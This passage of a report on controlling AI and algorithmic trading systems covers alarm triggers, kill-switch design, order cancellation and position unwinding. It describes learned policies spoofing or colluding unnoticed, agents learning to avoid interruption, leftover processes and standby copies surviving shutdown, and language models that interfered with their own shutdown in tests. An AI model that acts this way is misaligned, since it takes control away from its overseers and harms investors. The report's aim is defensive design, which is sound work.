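| Missing heartbeat | A program that has crashed or lost its connection | A program that runs normally and trades badly |
| Stale data | A frozen or delayed price feed | Data that is recent but false |
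| Departure from tested behaviour | Drift, and some faults nobody foresaw | Faults that were already present in testing |

A loss trigger can fire late because a firm's own orders move the price. Suppose a program buys 10,000 shares at an average of €20.20 and pushes the price up to €20.40. At the latest price, the firm appears to have made €2,000. If it can sell the shares for only €20.10 on average, it has really lost €1,000. The trigger works better if it values the position at what buyers in the order book would pay for all of it.

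High message rates are hard to interpret because a healthy algorithm also sends many orders on a busy day. When US exchanges began installing kill switches after Knight's loss, Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, reported doubts that an exchange could tell a runaway algorithm from a busy one, and fears that exchanges would set the limits too high to matter. The firm running the algorithm can detect a fault more easily because it knows how many orders its customers or its strategy called for.

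Comparing records avoids much of that guesswork. Article 17 requires firms to reconcile their own logs with those of venues, brokers and clearing houses, in real time where these supply the information in real time. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking an even simpler check, a comparison of the orders entering its router with those leaving it. The account that filled up on 1 August was where Knight put trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. Rapid growth in such an account is a strong sign of a fault. The firm only has to allow for the short delay before the venue's confirmations arrive.

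A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The code that makes trading decisions should send it, because a separate thread can keep sending heartbeats after that code has frozen.

Data can also be old without looking frozen. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend exercise, and one desk was still quoting prices from it when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million, and the SEC found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Comparing prices with a second source would catch this fault, but checking only that new messages keep arriving might not. Neither check would catch a new but false news report, such as the tariff rumour of April 2025.

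Departure from tested behaviour is the most useful trigger for a learned policy, because nobody has to know what the fault will be. The firm already has the policy's trading frequency, order sizes and cancellation rate from testing and the pilot, and can look for days or minutes outside those ranges. If a policy that should hedge its purchases stopped selling, for example, its ratio of sales to purchases would fall below the tested range. But unusual markets also make a policy that is working correctly behave unusually, so this trigger gives more false alarms than the others.

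### Too many false alarms

Suppose a firm checks one trigger every minute. With 250 trading days of six and a half hours, it makes 97,500 checks a year. If the trigger wrongly fires on 0.1% of them, it stops a healthy system about 98 times a year. If the system has one real fault a year and the trigger catches it, about one stop in 99 is justified. Staff may then dismiss the justified stop, as the Citigroup trader dismissed a correct pop-up warning.

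If each false stop costs €5,000 in missed trades, the trigger costs €490,000 a year. That is worth paying to prevent a loss as large as Knight's, but not one of €100,000. To have only one false stop a year, the firm would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, and raising the threshold that far might cause the trigger to miss the real fault too.

Combining signals works better. In the following table, the signals are independent, and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and catches 90% of faults.

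| Rule for stopping | False stops a year | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 98 | 90% |
| Both of two signals | 0.1 | 81% |
| Any two of three signals | 0.3 | 97% |

The third rule beats a single signal on both counts, but only if the signals are independent. Losses, message rates and unusual behaviour all rise in a volatile market. If a second signal also fires in 20% of the minutes when the first gives a false alarm, requiring both still leaves about 20 false stops a year, most of them probably on the busiest days. The firm should therefore combine signals that go wrong for different reasons. For example, a volatile market may set off the message-rate trigger, but it does not by itself make the firm's records differ from the venue's.

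The firm can also respond in steps. ESMA describes responses ranging from stopping an algorithm in one instrument or for one client, to stopping it entirely, to cancelling orders, leaving the market or using the kill functionality. It also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the monitoring staff. In the example above, a single signal might halve the maximum order size for a minute, and a second might stop the algorithm. If the smaller step costs €50 each time, 98 false alarms a year cost €4,900 instead of €490,000. For a fast system, these steps have to be automatic too.

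Some triggers should stop trading without a second signal. A position over its hard limit, or thousands of trades that belong to no order, cannot happen in a system that is working properly, so waiting for confirmation would only add to the damage. An unusual order size, by contrast, is only a statistical hint.

### Manipulation that looks like success

All these triggers detect something that has gone wrong for the firm. A learned policy that spoofs profitably can avoid them all, because the firm makes money, its records match the venue's and its positions stay small. Suppose the policy places an order to sell 5,000 shares, buys 500 while the price dips, and cancels the large order a second later. Even if it does this 40 times an hour, it sends only 120 messages. If it did the same in testing, its behaviour hasn't changed either.

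The firm has to search for the pattern itself, for instance by counting large orders cancelled just after a trade on the other side of the book. Market makers also legitimately cancel quotes after a trade, but they usually replace them at a new price. Repeatedly cancelling orders ten times the size of the trade without replacing them is much more suspicious.

Article 13 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its orders automatically for signs of manipulation. The system must be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. That may be soon enough for a person who tries something once, but a policy can repeat a profitable pattern hundreds of times before the next morning. The firm should therefore run the most important checks during the day and suspend the policy while someone reviews any alerts.

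### Collusion that nobody arranged

Learning systems might also reduce competition without breaking any rule that a single firm could check. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this in a simulated market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In the basic version, two AI traders know what an asset is worth and trade on that knowledge. Other participants trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price by learning from past orders. A new asset replaces the old one each period.

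Buying raises the price, so each trader's purchases reduce the other's profit. Suppose the asset is worth €1 more than the market expects, and every 1,200 shares bought raise its price by €1. If each trader maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, both buy 400 shares and make about €133. If both hold back and buy 300, they make €150 each. But either could make about €169 by buying 450, leaving the other with about €113. Holding back is therefore unstable unless something deters the traders from buying more.

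The AI traders used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value *Q* for every order size in every situation, and updates one entry after each trade:

*Q* ← (1 − *α*)*Q* + *α*(*π* + *ρ* max *Q*′)

Here *π* is the profit just made and max *Q*′ is the highest estimated value in the new situation. The weight on new experience, *α*, was 0.01, and the weight on the future, *ρ*, was 0.95. The traders could see the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but could not communicate. At first they often chose orders at random, then gradually settled on those with the highest estimated values. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, and a run ended only when neither trader had changed its strategy for a million periods.

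The traders learned to hold back and made more than competitive profits, in two different ways. The first arose when there was little random trading and many investors responded only to the price, so prices showed whether someone had bought too much. The traders normally held back, but after a large price move both traded aggressively for a while, which amounted to a punishment that nobody had programmed.

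When random trading was heavy, the same result came from a learning error. Suppose a large order is worth 10 on average and a small one 9. Leaving aside future profits, one unlucky loss of 500 cuts the trader's estimate for the large order to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. The trader now prefers the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the error remains. A gain of 500 raises the estimate to 14.9, but the trader then keeps placing large orders and the estimate falls back towards 10. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, both traders end up too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate.

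These results show that such collusion is possible, but not that it happens in real markets. The simulation had only two traders, and both knew the asset's value exactly. Their strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize, which at one period per millisecond is about six hours to 1.6 years of trading. Firms can train much faster in simulation, but a policy trained against simulated rivals has not learned to cooperate with real ones. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and Dou and colleagues were revising it for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

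Other studies disagree about how far the result extends. Collusion weakened in the experiments themselves when there were more traders. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a model in which five or more competitors brought prices to the competitive level. But it also describes a study by Cont and Xiong in which market makers using more advanced learning kept spreads above that level. Real markets can also be concentrated, as in the London races described earlier, where six firms won 82% of the races.

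The long training time may be a weakness specific to Q-learning. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports that newer methods reach above-competitive prices much faster, though in experiments where sellers set prices for products. Language models may behave differently. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarises a 2025 test in simulated auctions, where agents acting as sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other. Their tendency to collude also varied with the model and its instructions.

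The most serious criticism is that the traders may have learned badly. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reviews research that blames such results on poor exploration by unsophisticated algorithms, and finds no consensus. This explanation fits the "artificial stupidity" case, which its own paper attributes to a learning error. It fits the punishment case less well, although one reviewed study argues that the way these algorithms learn can produce apparent punishments that are not what keeps prices high.

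Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the traders in the Wharton paper had none. That is a fair point about blame, but investors get equally bad prices with or without one. Since there was no agreement, searching for messages between firms would find nothing.

A firm can test for punishment in a simulator by forcing one trader to buy much more than usual for a single period. If the firm's policy then trades aggressively for a while and later returns to holding back, it may have learned to punish. Researchers use a similar test on pricing algorithms. This test would miss the learning error, which involves no punishment. To find that error, the firm can keep the simulated rivals' strategies fixed and check whether its policy would have earned more with larger orders. In live trading,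 a firm sees only its own orders and unusually good profits, so a venue or regulator that can see every firm's orders has a better chance of noticing a fault.

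## Building and operating the kill switch

When an alert reveals a problem, the firm needs a way to stop the system at once. Under Article 12 of RTS 6, an investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it connects to. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality", and it covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent.

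Article 12 covers only cancelling orders. If a firm did nothing more, a faulty algorithm could place every cancelled order again. Article 14 partly fills this gap by requiring both a written policy on using the kill functionality and arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

### Knowing which orders to cancel

To cancel only one algorithm's orders, the firm needs an accurate, continuously updated inventory of its open orders at every venue. Each entry should give the algorithm, the trader, the venue, the connection, the unfilled quantity, the expiry date and the venue's latest message about the order. The algorithm inventories that the FCA found at most trading firms can't be used for this because they don't list each algorithm's open orders.

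The risk gateway should record each order before sending it. If it sends the order first and crashes before recording it, the venue holds an order that is missing from the firm's records. A stop aimed at one algorithm can also miss orders labelled with the wrong algorithm's name. If a firm has 10,000 resting orders worth €2,000 each and 1% are mislabelled, the stop could miss up to 100 orders, worth €200,000. A firm-wide stop is less exposed to labelling errors because the venue can cancel everything under the firm's name, but staff still need the inventory to check that nothing is left.

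For AI, the inventory should record more than Article 12 requires. One forecasting model may supply signals to five algorithms, so the entry for each order should include the model and its version. Otherwise, staff who discover a fault in the model won't know which algorithms to stop. Each trading agent also needs its own identifier. If three agents share a login, the venue's records show a single trader, and the firm can't stop one agent without stopping all three.

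### How much to stop

Some trading software offers very fine control. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for a tool the software company built to meet the EU rule, lists filters including account, trader, contract and algorithm. The user must confirm the request, which may take several seconds to carry out. The tool then reports how many orders it cancelled and any errors.

Exchange tools can be coarser. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes three levels at which trading can be stopped: a session identifier, a trading firm, or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, along with every other firm it clears. There is no level for a single algorithm, so a firm that wants to stop just one through CME's tool has to give it its own session identifier. If the algorithm uses three identifiers, staff must send three separate instructions.

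| Scope | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument | Bad price data for one share | A strategy keeps trading the instrument that was meant to offset it |
| One strategy | It departs from its tested behaviour while others look normal | The same faulty model is also feeding other strategies |
| One desk | Several strategies share a model or data feed | Healthy strategies stop as well |
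| The whole firm | Nobody can tell where the orders come from | All the firm's quotes and hedges disappear together |

A stop does the least damage when it has the narrowest scope that is certain to contain the fault. Knight's staff could not tell where their positions were coming from, so the bottom row was the right choice. When staff are fairly sure where the fault is, they can stop one strategy and set a two-second timer. If the firm's position is still growing when the timer ends, the gateway widens the stop to the desk.

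### The order of the steps

The firm has several ways to interrupt a system, and each leaves something running.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new orders at the gateway | New orders by that route | Resting orders, and any order already on its way |
| Cancel resting orders | Further trades on those orders | Trades made before the cancellation arrives |
| Disconnect from the venue | Messages in both directions | Resting orders, unless the venue cancels them |
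| Revoke credentials | New logins | Resting orders, and sometimes sessions already open |
| Halt the program | New decisions | Everything the program has already started |

In most cases, the safe sequence is to follow the table from top to bottom, with a check against the venue's records before disconnecting. If a firm cancels orders before it blocks new ones, its program may treat the cancellations as routine and replace the orders. At 200 orders a second, the program could place up to 600 new orders during a cancellation that takes three seconds.

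If the firm disconnects too early, it can no longer cancel orders or see what has traded. CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that when the exchange closes the port of a misbehaving session, orders already entered stay active unless the firm has set them to cancel automatically. Revoking credentials early also stops the firm from cancelling orders if the cancelling tool uses the same login as the program. Halting the program can wait until last because the gateway is already blocking its orders, and an agent's working memory may contain the only clue to what it was trying to do.

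A total block can also prevent the firm from completing a hedge. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, accepts that a kill switch may let through orders that reduce risk and refuse those that add to it. If an AI system is faulty, it is safer to keep blocking all its orders and have a trader or a fallback system send any orders that reduce risk.

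The order of steps needs more care when the firm uses an exchange's own switch. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, the block takes effect in less than a second, though the cancellations may take longer. The switch does not cancel mass quotes, the messages in which a market maker updates many prices at once. CME Group's *Message Impact* explains that, during the block, the exchange also rejects the firm's requests to cancel a particular order, check its status or withdraw quotes in one instrument. The exchange still accepts a request to cancel all the firm's quotes. A market maker should therefore withdraw its quotes before using the exchange's switch, or at least have the cancel-all request ready.

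If an outsider has stolen a login and is sending orders from another computer, blocking the firm's gateway will not stop those orders. The firm should go straight to the venue's block and revoke the login.

### A stop in milliseconds

Suppose an algorithm owns 300 shares. It has two resting orders, A to buy 700 shares at €20.02 and B to buy 500 at €20.01. Messages take four milliseconds to travel between the firm and the venue. One millisecond before the firm decides to stop, the algorithm sends order C, to buy another 300 at €20.02.

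| Time | Event | Shares the firm may own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gateway starts refusing new orders | 300 to 1,800 |
| 1 ms | The gateway sends cancellations for A, B and C | 300 to 1,800 |
| 3 ms | C reaches the venue and joins the book | 300 to 1,800 |
| 4 ms | A seller trades with all of A | 300 to 1,800 |
| 5 ms | The venue cancels B and C, and rejects the cancellation of A as too late | 300 to 1,800 |
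| 8 ms | The report of A's trade reaches the firm | 1,000 to 1,800 |
| 9 ms | Confirmation for C arrives, then the connection fails before B's does | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| 109 ms | After waiting 100 ms, the gateway asks about B by another route | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| 120 ms | The venue's records show that it cancelled B untraded | 1,000 |

The last column shows what the firm can know from the messages received. By the fifth millisecond the venue has decided the outcome of all three orders, but the firm remains uncertain for another 115 milliseconds. If the firm guessed at 9 ms that B had traded, and therefore sold 1,500 shares, it would end up 500 short. If it guessed that B had not traded and was wrong, it would own 500 shares that nobody was managing. Until the venue responds, B should stay in the inventory as "unknown" and count in full against the position limit. Sending B's cancellation again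 is harmless.

The second route could be a drop copy, a near-real-time report of a firm's orders and trades that the venue sends separately from the trading connection. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) recommends comparing the drop copy with the firm's own records. It also argues that a message-rate limit should never reject a cancellation, which is stricter than the reserved allowance suggested earlier.

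Order C was easy to cancel because its cancellation followed it along the same connection. If the cancellation had taken a faster, separate route, it could have reached the venue before C did. The venue would have rejected the cancellation because it had not yet received C, and C would then have joined the book with no other cancellation on its way. A tool that cancels by a separate route should repeat the cancellation once every message sent before the stop has had time to arrive.

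### Cancel-on-disconnect

If a firm loses its connection to a venue, it may be unable to cancel its orders there. Many venues therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels the firm's resting orders after the connection drops.

CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how the exchange handles the orders of a firm that has stopped sending messages. If a firm sends nothing for longer than its chosen heartbeat interval, the exchange sends a test request. If the firm sends no message of any kind by the end of the next interval, the exchange closes the connection and tries to cancel the firm's resting orders. With a 10-second interval, this would take about 20 seconds, and nobody would be updating the firm's prices in the meantime. The service is on by default for new session identifiers, and a firm has to ask for its removal.

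Several kinds of order survive:

- orders that stay valid until the firm cancels them or until a set date
- orders from a trader whom the firm has not registered for the service on that session
- all orders, if the program logs out normally
- all orders, if a backup connection takes over
- all orders, if the market is in a period before the opening when it accepts no cancellations

A normal logout is the easiest case to overlook. A shutdown script that logs out correctly leaves every order in the market, whereas pulling out the cable would have cancelled most of them. The script has to cancel the orders and confirm that they are cancelled before it logs out.

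Other exchanges handle lost connections differently. Under Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, the exchange cancels a firm's orders after two silent intervals of at least five seconds each, and the firm can choose to include long-dated orders. On the Canadian markets that TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect* covers, the service also blocks the session from sending new orders, but it doesn't cancel long-dated orders or those meant for the closing auction. A firm that trades on all three exchanges can't assume that a lost connection will have the same result on each.

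An AI system that trades through a broker has less protection. According to FIA, if the customer loses contact with the broker, the broker typically does not pass a cancellation on to the exchange, and the customer has to phone. This was the practice in futures markets in 2024, and a private investor should ask whether it also applies to their agent's broker.

FIA wants the automatic cancellation of orders on disconnection to remain optional because it can add to a firm's risk. For example, if a firm owns 1,000 shares and has a resting order to sell them, a failed connection could lead the venue to cancel that order and leave the firm with shares it can't sell. FIA also thinks exchanges should cancel orders separately for each session. A firm could then avoid the problem by placing orders that open positions on a session with automatic cancellation turned on, and orders that close them on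 a session with it turned off.

Cancel-on-disconnect does nothing about a program that trades badly over a healthy connection. It complements the firm's own switch and can't replace it.

### Requirements for the switch itself

The switch should not depend on anything the AI could break. It needs its own computer, its own login and, if possible, its own network connection. It also has to work without a reply from the AI, because an agent may not obey an ordinary message telling it to stop. FIA recommends that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to use the switch, and that exchanges provide a separate way to view and cancel orders. A serious network failure at the firm can disable that route too. Cancel-on-disconnect is then the only automatic protection left, and the firm's only other option is the telephone.

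Cancelling orders by phone takes preparation. CME Group accepts calls only from authorised contacts, who must identify themselves and answer security questions before each cancellation. They must also list the orders by priority. A firm that keeps its order inventory only on the failed servers can't supply that list, so it should keep a current copy elsewhere.

Trading should also stop by default when the switch loses contact with the gateway. For example, the gateway can accept orders only while it holds a valid permit, which the risk monitor renews every second and which expires three seconds after its last renewal. If the monitor crashes or someone cuts its connection to the gateway, new orders stop within three seconds without a stop command. A fault in the monitor would also stop a healthy trading system, so the firm needs a second monitor.

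After a stop, nothing should restart automatically. Server software often relaunches a program that has crashed, and it may treat a deliberate halt as a crash. The firm should store the stop as a setting outside the program, and both the program and the gateway should check that setting before doing anything else. Exchange blocks can also expire. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, the exchange refuses orders until someone resets the switch or the system restarts for the next trading segment. If a firm relied on this block alone, its faulty algorithm could resume trading after a routine restart.

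A named person should decide when trading resumes. FinanceFeeds reports that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to have both manual and automated kill switches and to require manual intervention before a restart. The regulator also expects a firm's governance rules to assign an owner to these controls (PRA (2018)). Exchange software does not always reserve the decision to resume for one person. At CME, if several administrators at a trading firm have access, one can remove a block that another imposed. They can't remove a block imposed by the clearing firm, which fits FIA's principle that a trader should never be able to override a broker's stop. Cboe's documents are inconsistent about resets. One requires every reset request to go to the exchange's trade desk, while Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* also lets the firm that activated the switch reset it online. A firm should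 ask the exchange how resets work before it needs one.

An attacker could misuse the switch, for instance to remove a market maker's quotes when doing so benefits the attacker. Article 18 of RTS 6 requires firms to limit the number of people with critical access to their systems and to monitor what they do. It makes sense to set stricter conditions for restarting than for stopping. For example, a firm might let any trader stop one strategy but require a senior risk manager for a firm-wide stop and two people for any restart. The firm can let an agent stop itself but should not let it lift a stop.

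The firm also needs full control over systems it buys from others. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. ESMA also lists changes to the kill switch's logic among those that may require new tests.

### Automatic or human activation

FIA describes using a kill switch as a last resort that calls for judgement. It suggests that the switch may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. That is too optimistic, because the controls can fail, as they did in 2021 when a software bug switched off three of Citigroup's checks. But FIA is right that a wide stop has consequences that can't be assessed by a simple trigger.

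A rough calculation shows when it is worth waiting for a person. Suppose a false firm-wide stop costs €200,000 in missed trades and broken hedges, and a person needs 30 seconds to decide. If a real fault costs €10,000 a second, waiting costs €300,000. With *p* as the chance that an alarm is real, stopping automatically is better when

*p* × €300,000 > (1 − *p*) × €200,000

which means when *p* is above 40%. For a slow agent that could lose only €50 in those 30 seconds, *p* would have to exceed 99.97%, so a person should decide. The calculation assumes that someone is at the desk and makes the right decision.

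Most firms with fast systems will need both automatic and manual stops. An automatic stop suits a single strategy, where a mistaken stop costs little and is easy to reverse. A person can decide on the firm-wide stop if the firm can survive the delay. Someone who can guess the trigger for an automatic stop may be able to set it off with false data.

### Stopping an agent that runs in several places

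Halting a trading agent is harder than halting an ordinary algorithm because the agent's work may be spread over several machines. For example, an agent that manages a share portfolio might start a second program to watch prices, schedule a sale for the next morning, queue a request and ask an outside research service to report back. A copy of the agent could also be standing by in another data centre in case the first one fails.

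Ending an AI agent's main process doesn't stop everything the agent has set in motion. A price watcher it started keeps running and may still place orders. A sale scheduled for the morning goes ahead, and another machine picks up any request left in the queue. Worst of all, a standby copy may register the shutdown as a failure and take over. *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an analysis in the financial technology trade publication A-Team Insight, makes the same point about capital markets, where firms build their systems to survive the loss of a server or a whole data centre. It proposes revoking credentials, suspending access to other software, freezing task queues and blocking tools. The article reports no actual case of a trading agent that kept running after shutdown.

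Revoking the permission to trade that every process needs is better than finding and stopping each one, which takes time and is easy to get wrong. To make this possible, the permit described above can carry a number. Suppose the agent and everything it starts hold permit 41. When the operator stops the agent, the gateway raises the lowest number it will accept to 42. It then refuses the price watcher's orders, the queued request and the next morning's sale, even if nobody knew they existed. Only the person who approves a restart can issue permit 42.

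A kill switch at the gateway works only for orders that pass through it. If the agent has a login for a second broker, the firm also has to revoke that login and cancel any orders resting there. Revocation may not take effect at once, because many services issue temporary access tokens that stay valid until they expire. A one-hour token gives a forgotten process up to an hour of access, while a five-minute token limits it to five minutes. The firm also has to revoke access to tools that can do harm without trading, such as those that send e-mails or move money.

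The standby copy of an agent should read the stop setting before it takes over, and it should stay off if the network is down and it can't reach the setting. This makes the system less reliable, since a network fault can keep the standby copy off even when nobody has stopped the agent. For a service that must keep running, the firm is better off with a simpler fallback system than with a second copy of an agent it may have stopped for good reason.

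After the stop, staff still have to find the agent's leftover work, because it could resume as soon as they issue a new permit. The operator can make this search manageable by requiring the agent to start programs, schedule jobs and call outside services only through a component that records each one.

### How learning can change the response to a stop

A system that keeps learning while it trades may also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns in the long run to act in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted.

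Suppose a learned policy chooses each morning between a small purchase, which earns €40, and a large one, which earns €100 if the policy holds it until the afternoon but loses €60 if it sells immediately. The operator dislikes large positions and forces an immediate sale half the time.

Some learning methods value an action by what actually happened next. They value the large purchase at 0.5 × €100 − 0.5 × €60 = €20, so the policy switches to the small one. The operator may be happy with the small purchase in this case, but the policy has learned to avoid being stopped. The same process would favour any other behaviour that makes a stop less likely, such as keeping positions just below the trigger.

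Q-learning, the method used in the collusion experiments described earlier, bases an action's value on the best next step available. After the large purchase, the best step is to wait until the afternoon, so the purchase keeps its value of €100 however often the operator intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a common alternative, is not safely interruptible because it learns from the next action actually taken, but they showed how to modify it to fix this.

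The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the agent encounters infinitely often. It also assumes that the operator lets the agent run uninterrupted often enough to learn what happens when it isn't stopped. Live markets don't repeat themselves this way, and modern policies use neural networks to estimate values for situations the agent has never encountered, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

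The proof also treats an interruption as a change to the agent's own action, so in the trading example the firm must record the forced sale as a separate action. If it attributes the €60 loss to the purchase instead, Q-learning also values the purchase at €20 and learns to avoid stops. Freezing the live version does not prevent this if a firm later retrains the policy on live records, so the firm should mark every period in which it intervened.

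A drawback of safe interruptibility is that the policy learns nothing from the stops, so it will keep making the large purchase. If the purchase is a mistake, the firm has to change the reward or set a lower limit.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, analyzes when an agent has a reason to let a person switch it off. The agent's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose a trading agent sees a 60% chance that a trade would be worth €1,000 to the client and a 40% chance that it would cost the client €800, while the client knows which is true.

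| The agent's choice | Good trade (60%) | Bad trade (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at once | €1,000 | −€800 | €280 |
| Switch itself off | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Let the client decide | €1,000 | €0 | €600 |

Letting the client decide is worth €320 more than trading at once, because the client blocks only the bad trade. In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the person, deferring to them is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is never less than the value of acting at once, which is the average of *U*, or of doing nothing, which is zero.

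If the client makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth €600 − €920*e*, so trading at once is better when *e* exceeds about 35%. Trading at once is also better if waiting for an answer costs more than €320, as it easily could in a fast market. An agent that is certain of the trade's value gains nothing by deferring, even if its certainty comes from a programming error. An ordinary learned policy is fairly close to this case, because its designers give it a profit figure to maximise and don't build in any uncertainty about whether profit is all the firm wants.

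In artificial tests, including some by Palisade Research in 2025, several language models interfered with their own shutdown. A firm should therefore design the switch to work whether or not the agent cooperates, and keep it on systems the agent cannot access.

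## Closing positions, keeping essential services running and restarting

After a kill switch has cancelled every order, the firm still owns whatever the AI bought and owes whatever it sold without owning. Suppose a program is meant to buy $50 million of shares and sell index futures of the same value as a hedge, but the kill switch stops it after it has bought all the shares and sold only $20 million of futures. The firm loses about $300,000 for every 1% the market falls. Selling another $30 million of futures would complete the hedge. Selling all the shares while keeping the futures would leave the firm with a $20 million bet on a falling market, so staff have to check both positions before they trade.

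A firm also has to keep funding its open positions after a stop. Anyone who trades through a central counterparty has to post margin, which is money or securities to cover possible losses, and pay in more when prices move against them. If a firm holds $200 million of futures and the price falls 2%, it owes $4 million, usually by the next morning, even if the program that bought the futures is off. If the firm misses the payment, its clearing firm can close the position at a time the trading firm would not have chosen. The staff who pay margin therefore need to hear about a stop as soon as the traders do.

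### What EU rules require of a shutdown

Article 14 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down its trading algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have written arrangements for managing the algorithm's outstanding orders and positions by other means. The firm must consider scenarios such as the loss of its systems, staff, offices, data centres or outside suppliers, and the loss or alteration of critical data. For an agent built on another company's language model, a supplier outage may be the most likely of these. The firm must also train its staff on its continuity plan and test the plan every year.

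Articles 16 and 17 list an orderly withdrawal from the market among the possible responses to an alert or a triggered post-trade control. Neither sets a speed for selling or a limit on how far the firm may move the price. A useful plan sets both as numbers. For example, the firm might sell no more than 10% of the shares traded in any half hour, and pause if the price falls 2 percentage points more than a comparable index.

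### Four ways to deal with a position

| Response | When it fits | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The position is small or already offset, the market is closed, or the firm does not yet know what it owns | A risk manager, who sets a time for the next decision |
| Hedge | The position is hard to sell, but something closely related trades easily | A trader, or simple code that can trade only the hedge |
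| Sell gradually | The position is large for its market, and the firm can pay margin in the meantime | A conventional execution algorithm, with a trader watching |
| Sell at once | The position is small for its market, or the firm could not survive a further loss | A trader, or an automatic rule for small positions |

If the AI sold shares the firm did not own, "sell" here means "buy back". The stopped AI should not carry out any of these responses, even if its forecasts still look sensible.

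Holding open positions is usually right for the first few minutes, while staff confirm what the firm owns. It becomes dangerous when nobody sets a deadline and the positions stay open because no one wants to take the loss.

A hedge works quickly but is rarely exact. Shares in one company can fall while the index rises, and the firm would then lose on both the shares and the futures it sold to protect them. The firm also has two positions to close later instead of one.

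### What it costs to sell $200 million of shares

Suppose the AI has left the firm with $200 million of one company's shares. On a normal day, $2 billion of these shares change hands and the price typically moves 2%, so the position equals 10% of daily volume. The square-root rule mentioned earlier, in its full form, estimates how far a sale will move the price:

*I* = *c* *σ* √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is the price move, *σ* the daily volatility, *Q* the size of the sale, *V* the daily volume and *c* a coefficient that researchers estimate from past trades. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) describes a version in which *c* is 1. The expected move is then 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%, which on $200 million comes to about $1.3 million.

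This estimate is cautious because it applies the full price drop to every share, even though the first shares sell before the price has fallen far. If the price follows the same square-root curve throughout the sale, the average share loses two-thirds as much and the cost is about $0.8 million.

Keeping the shares for a day avoids that cost for the moment but exposes the firm to price moves. A one-standard-deviation daily move, 2% here, would make or lose the firm $4 million. The table compares keeping the shares with the alternatives, assuming prices move evenly through a 6.5-hour trading day. The hedge is an index future with a correlation of 0.8 to the share.

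| Response | Selling cost | Typical gain or loss from price moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold for a day | None yet | $4.0 million |
| Hedge, then hold for a day | None yet, apart from the cost of the hedge | $2.4 million |
| Sell evenly over a day | $1.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Sell evenly over an hour | At least $1.3 million | $0.9 million |

The options in the first two rows mostly postpone the cost of selling. Holding avoids it only if the firm keeps the shares or finds an offsetting trade, such as a client who wants to buy them. Selling within an hour would amount to about 65% of the normal trading in that hour, so the true cost would probably be well above $1.3 million.

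The right choice also depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. If it has $5 million of spare capital, a 2.5% fall in the price would use it up. If daily price changes follow a bell curve, that happens on about 11% of days, so the firm has good reason to pay $1.3 million to get out. A firm with $500 million of spare capital could wait for a better price, if it wants to bet on this company.

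### How far to trust the estimate

There is strong evidence that, in normal markets, an order's price impact grows with the square root of its size. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. It treated a trader's consecutive purchases or sales of a share as one large order, and estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 sets of data. The average was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. Simulations with an exact square root gave the same average, which suggests that the small difference comes from the estimation method.

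The coefficient *c* is much less certain. In the Tokyo data, it averaged 0.84 across shares but 1.5 across traders, which would put the cost of the example sale at $1.1 million or $1.9 million. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for the risk of counting several traders' orders as one. These values imply costs of $0.9 million and $0.4 million. However, the average impacts in the paper correspond to orders of roughly 0.1% to 0.7% of daily volume, so the values may not hold for a sale of 10%.

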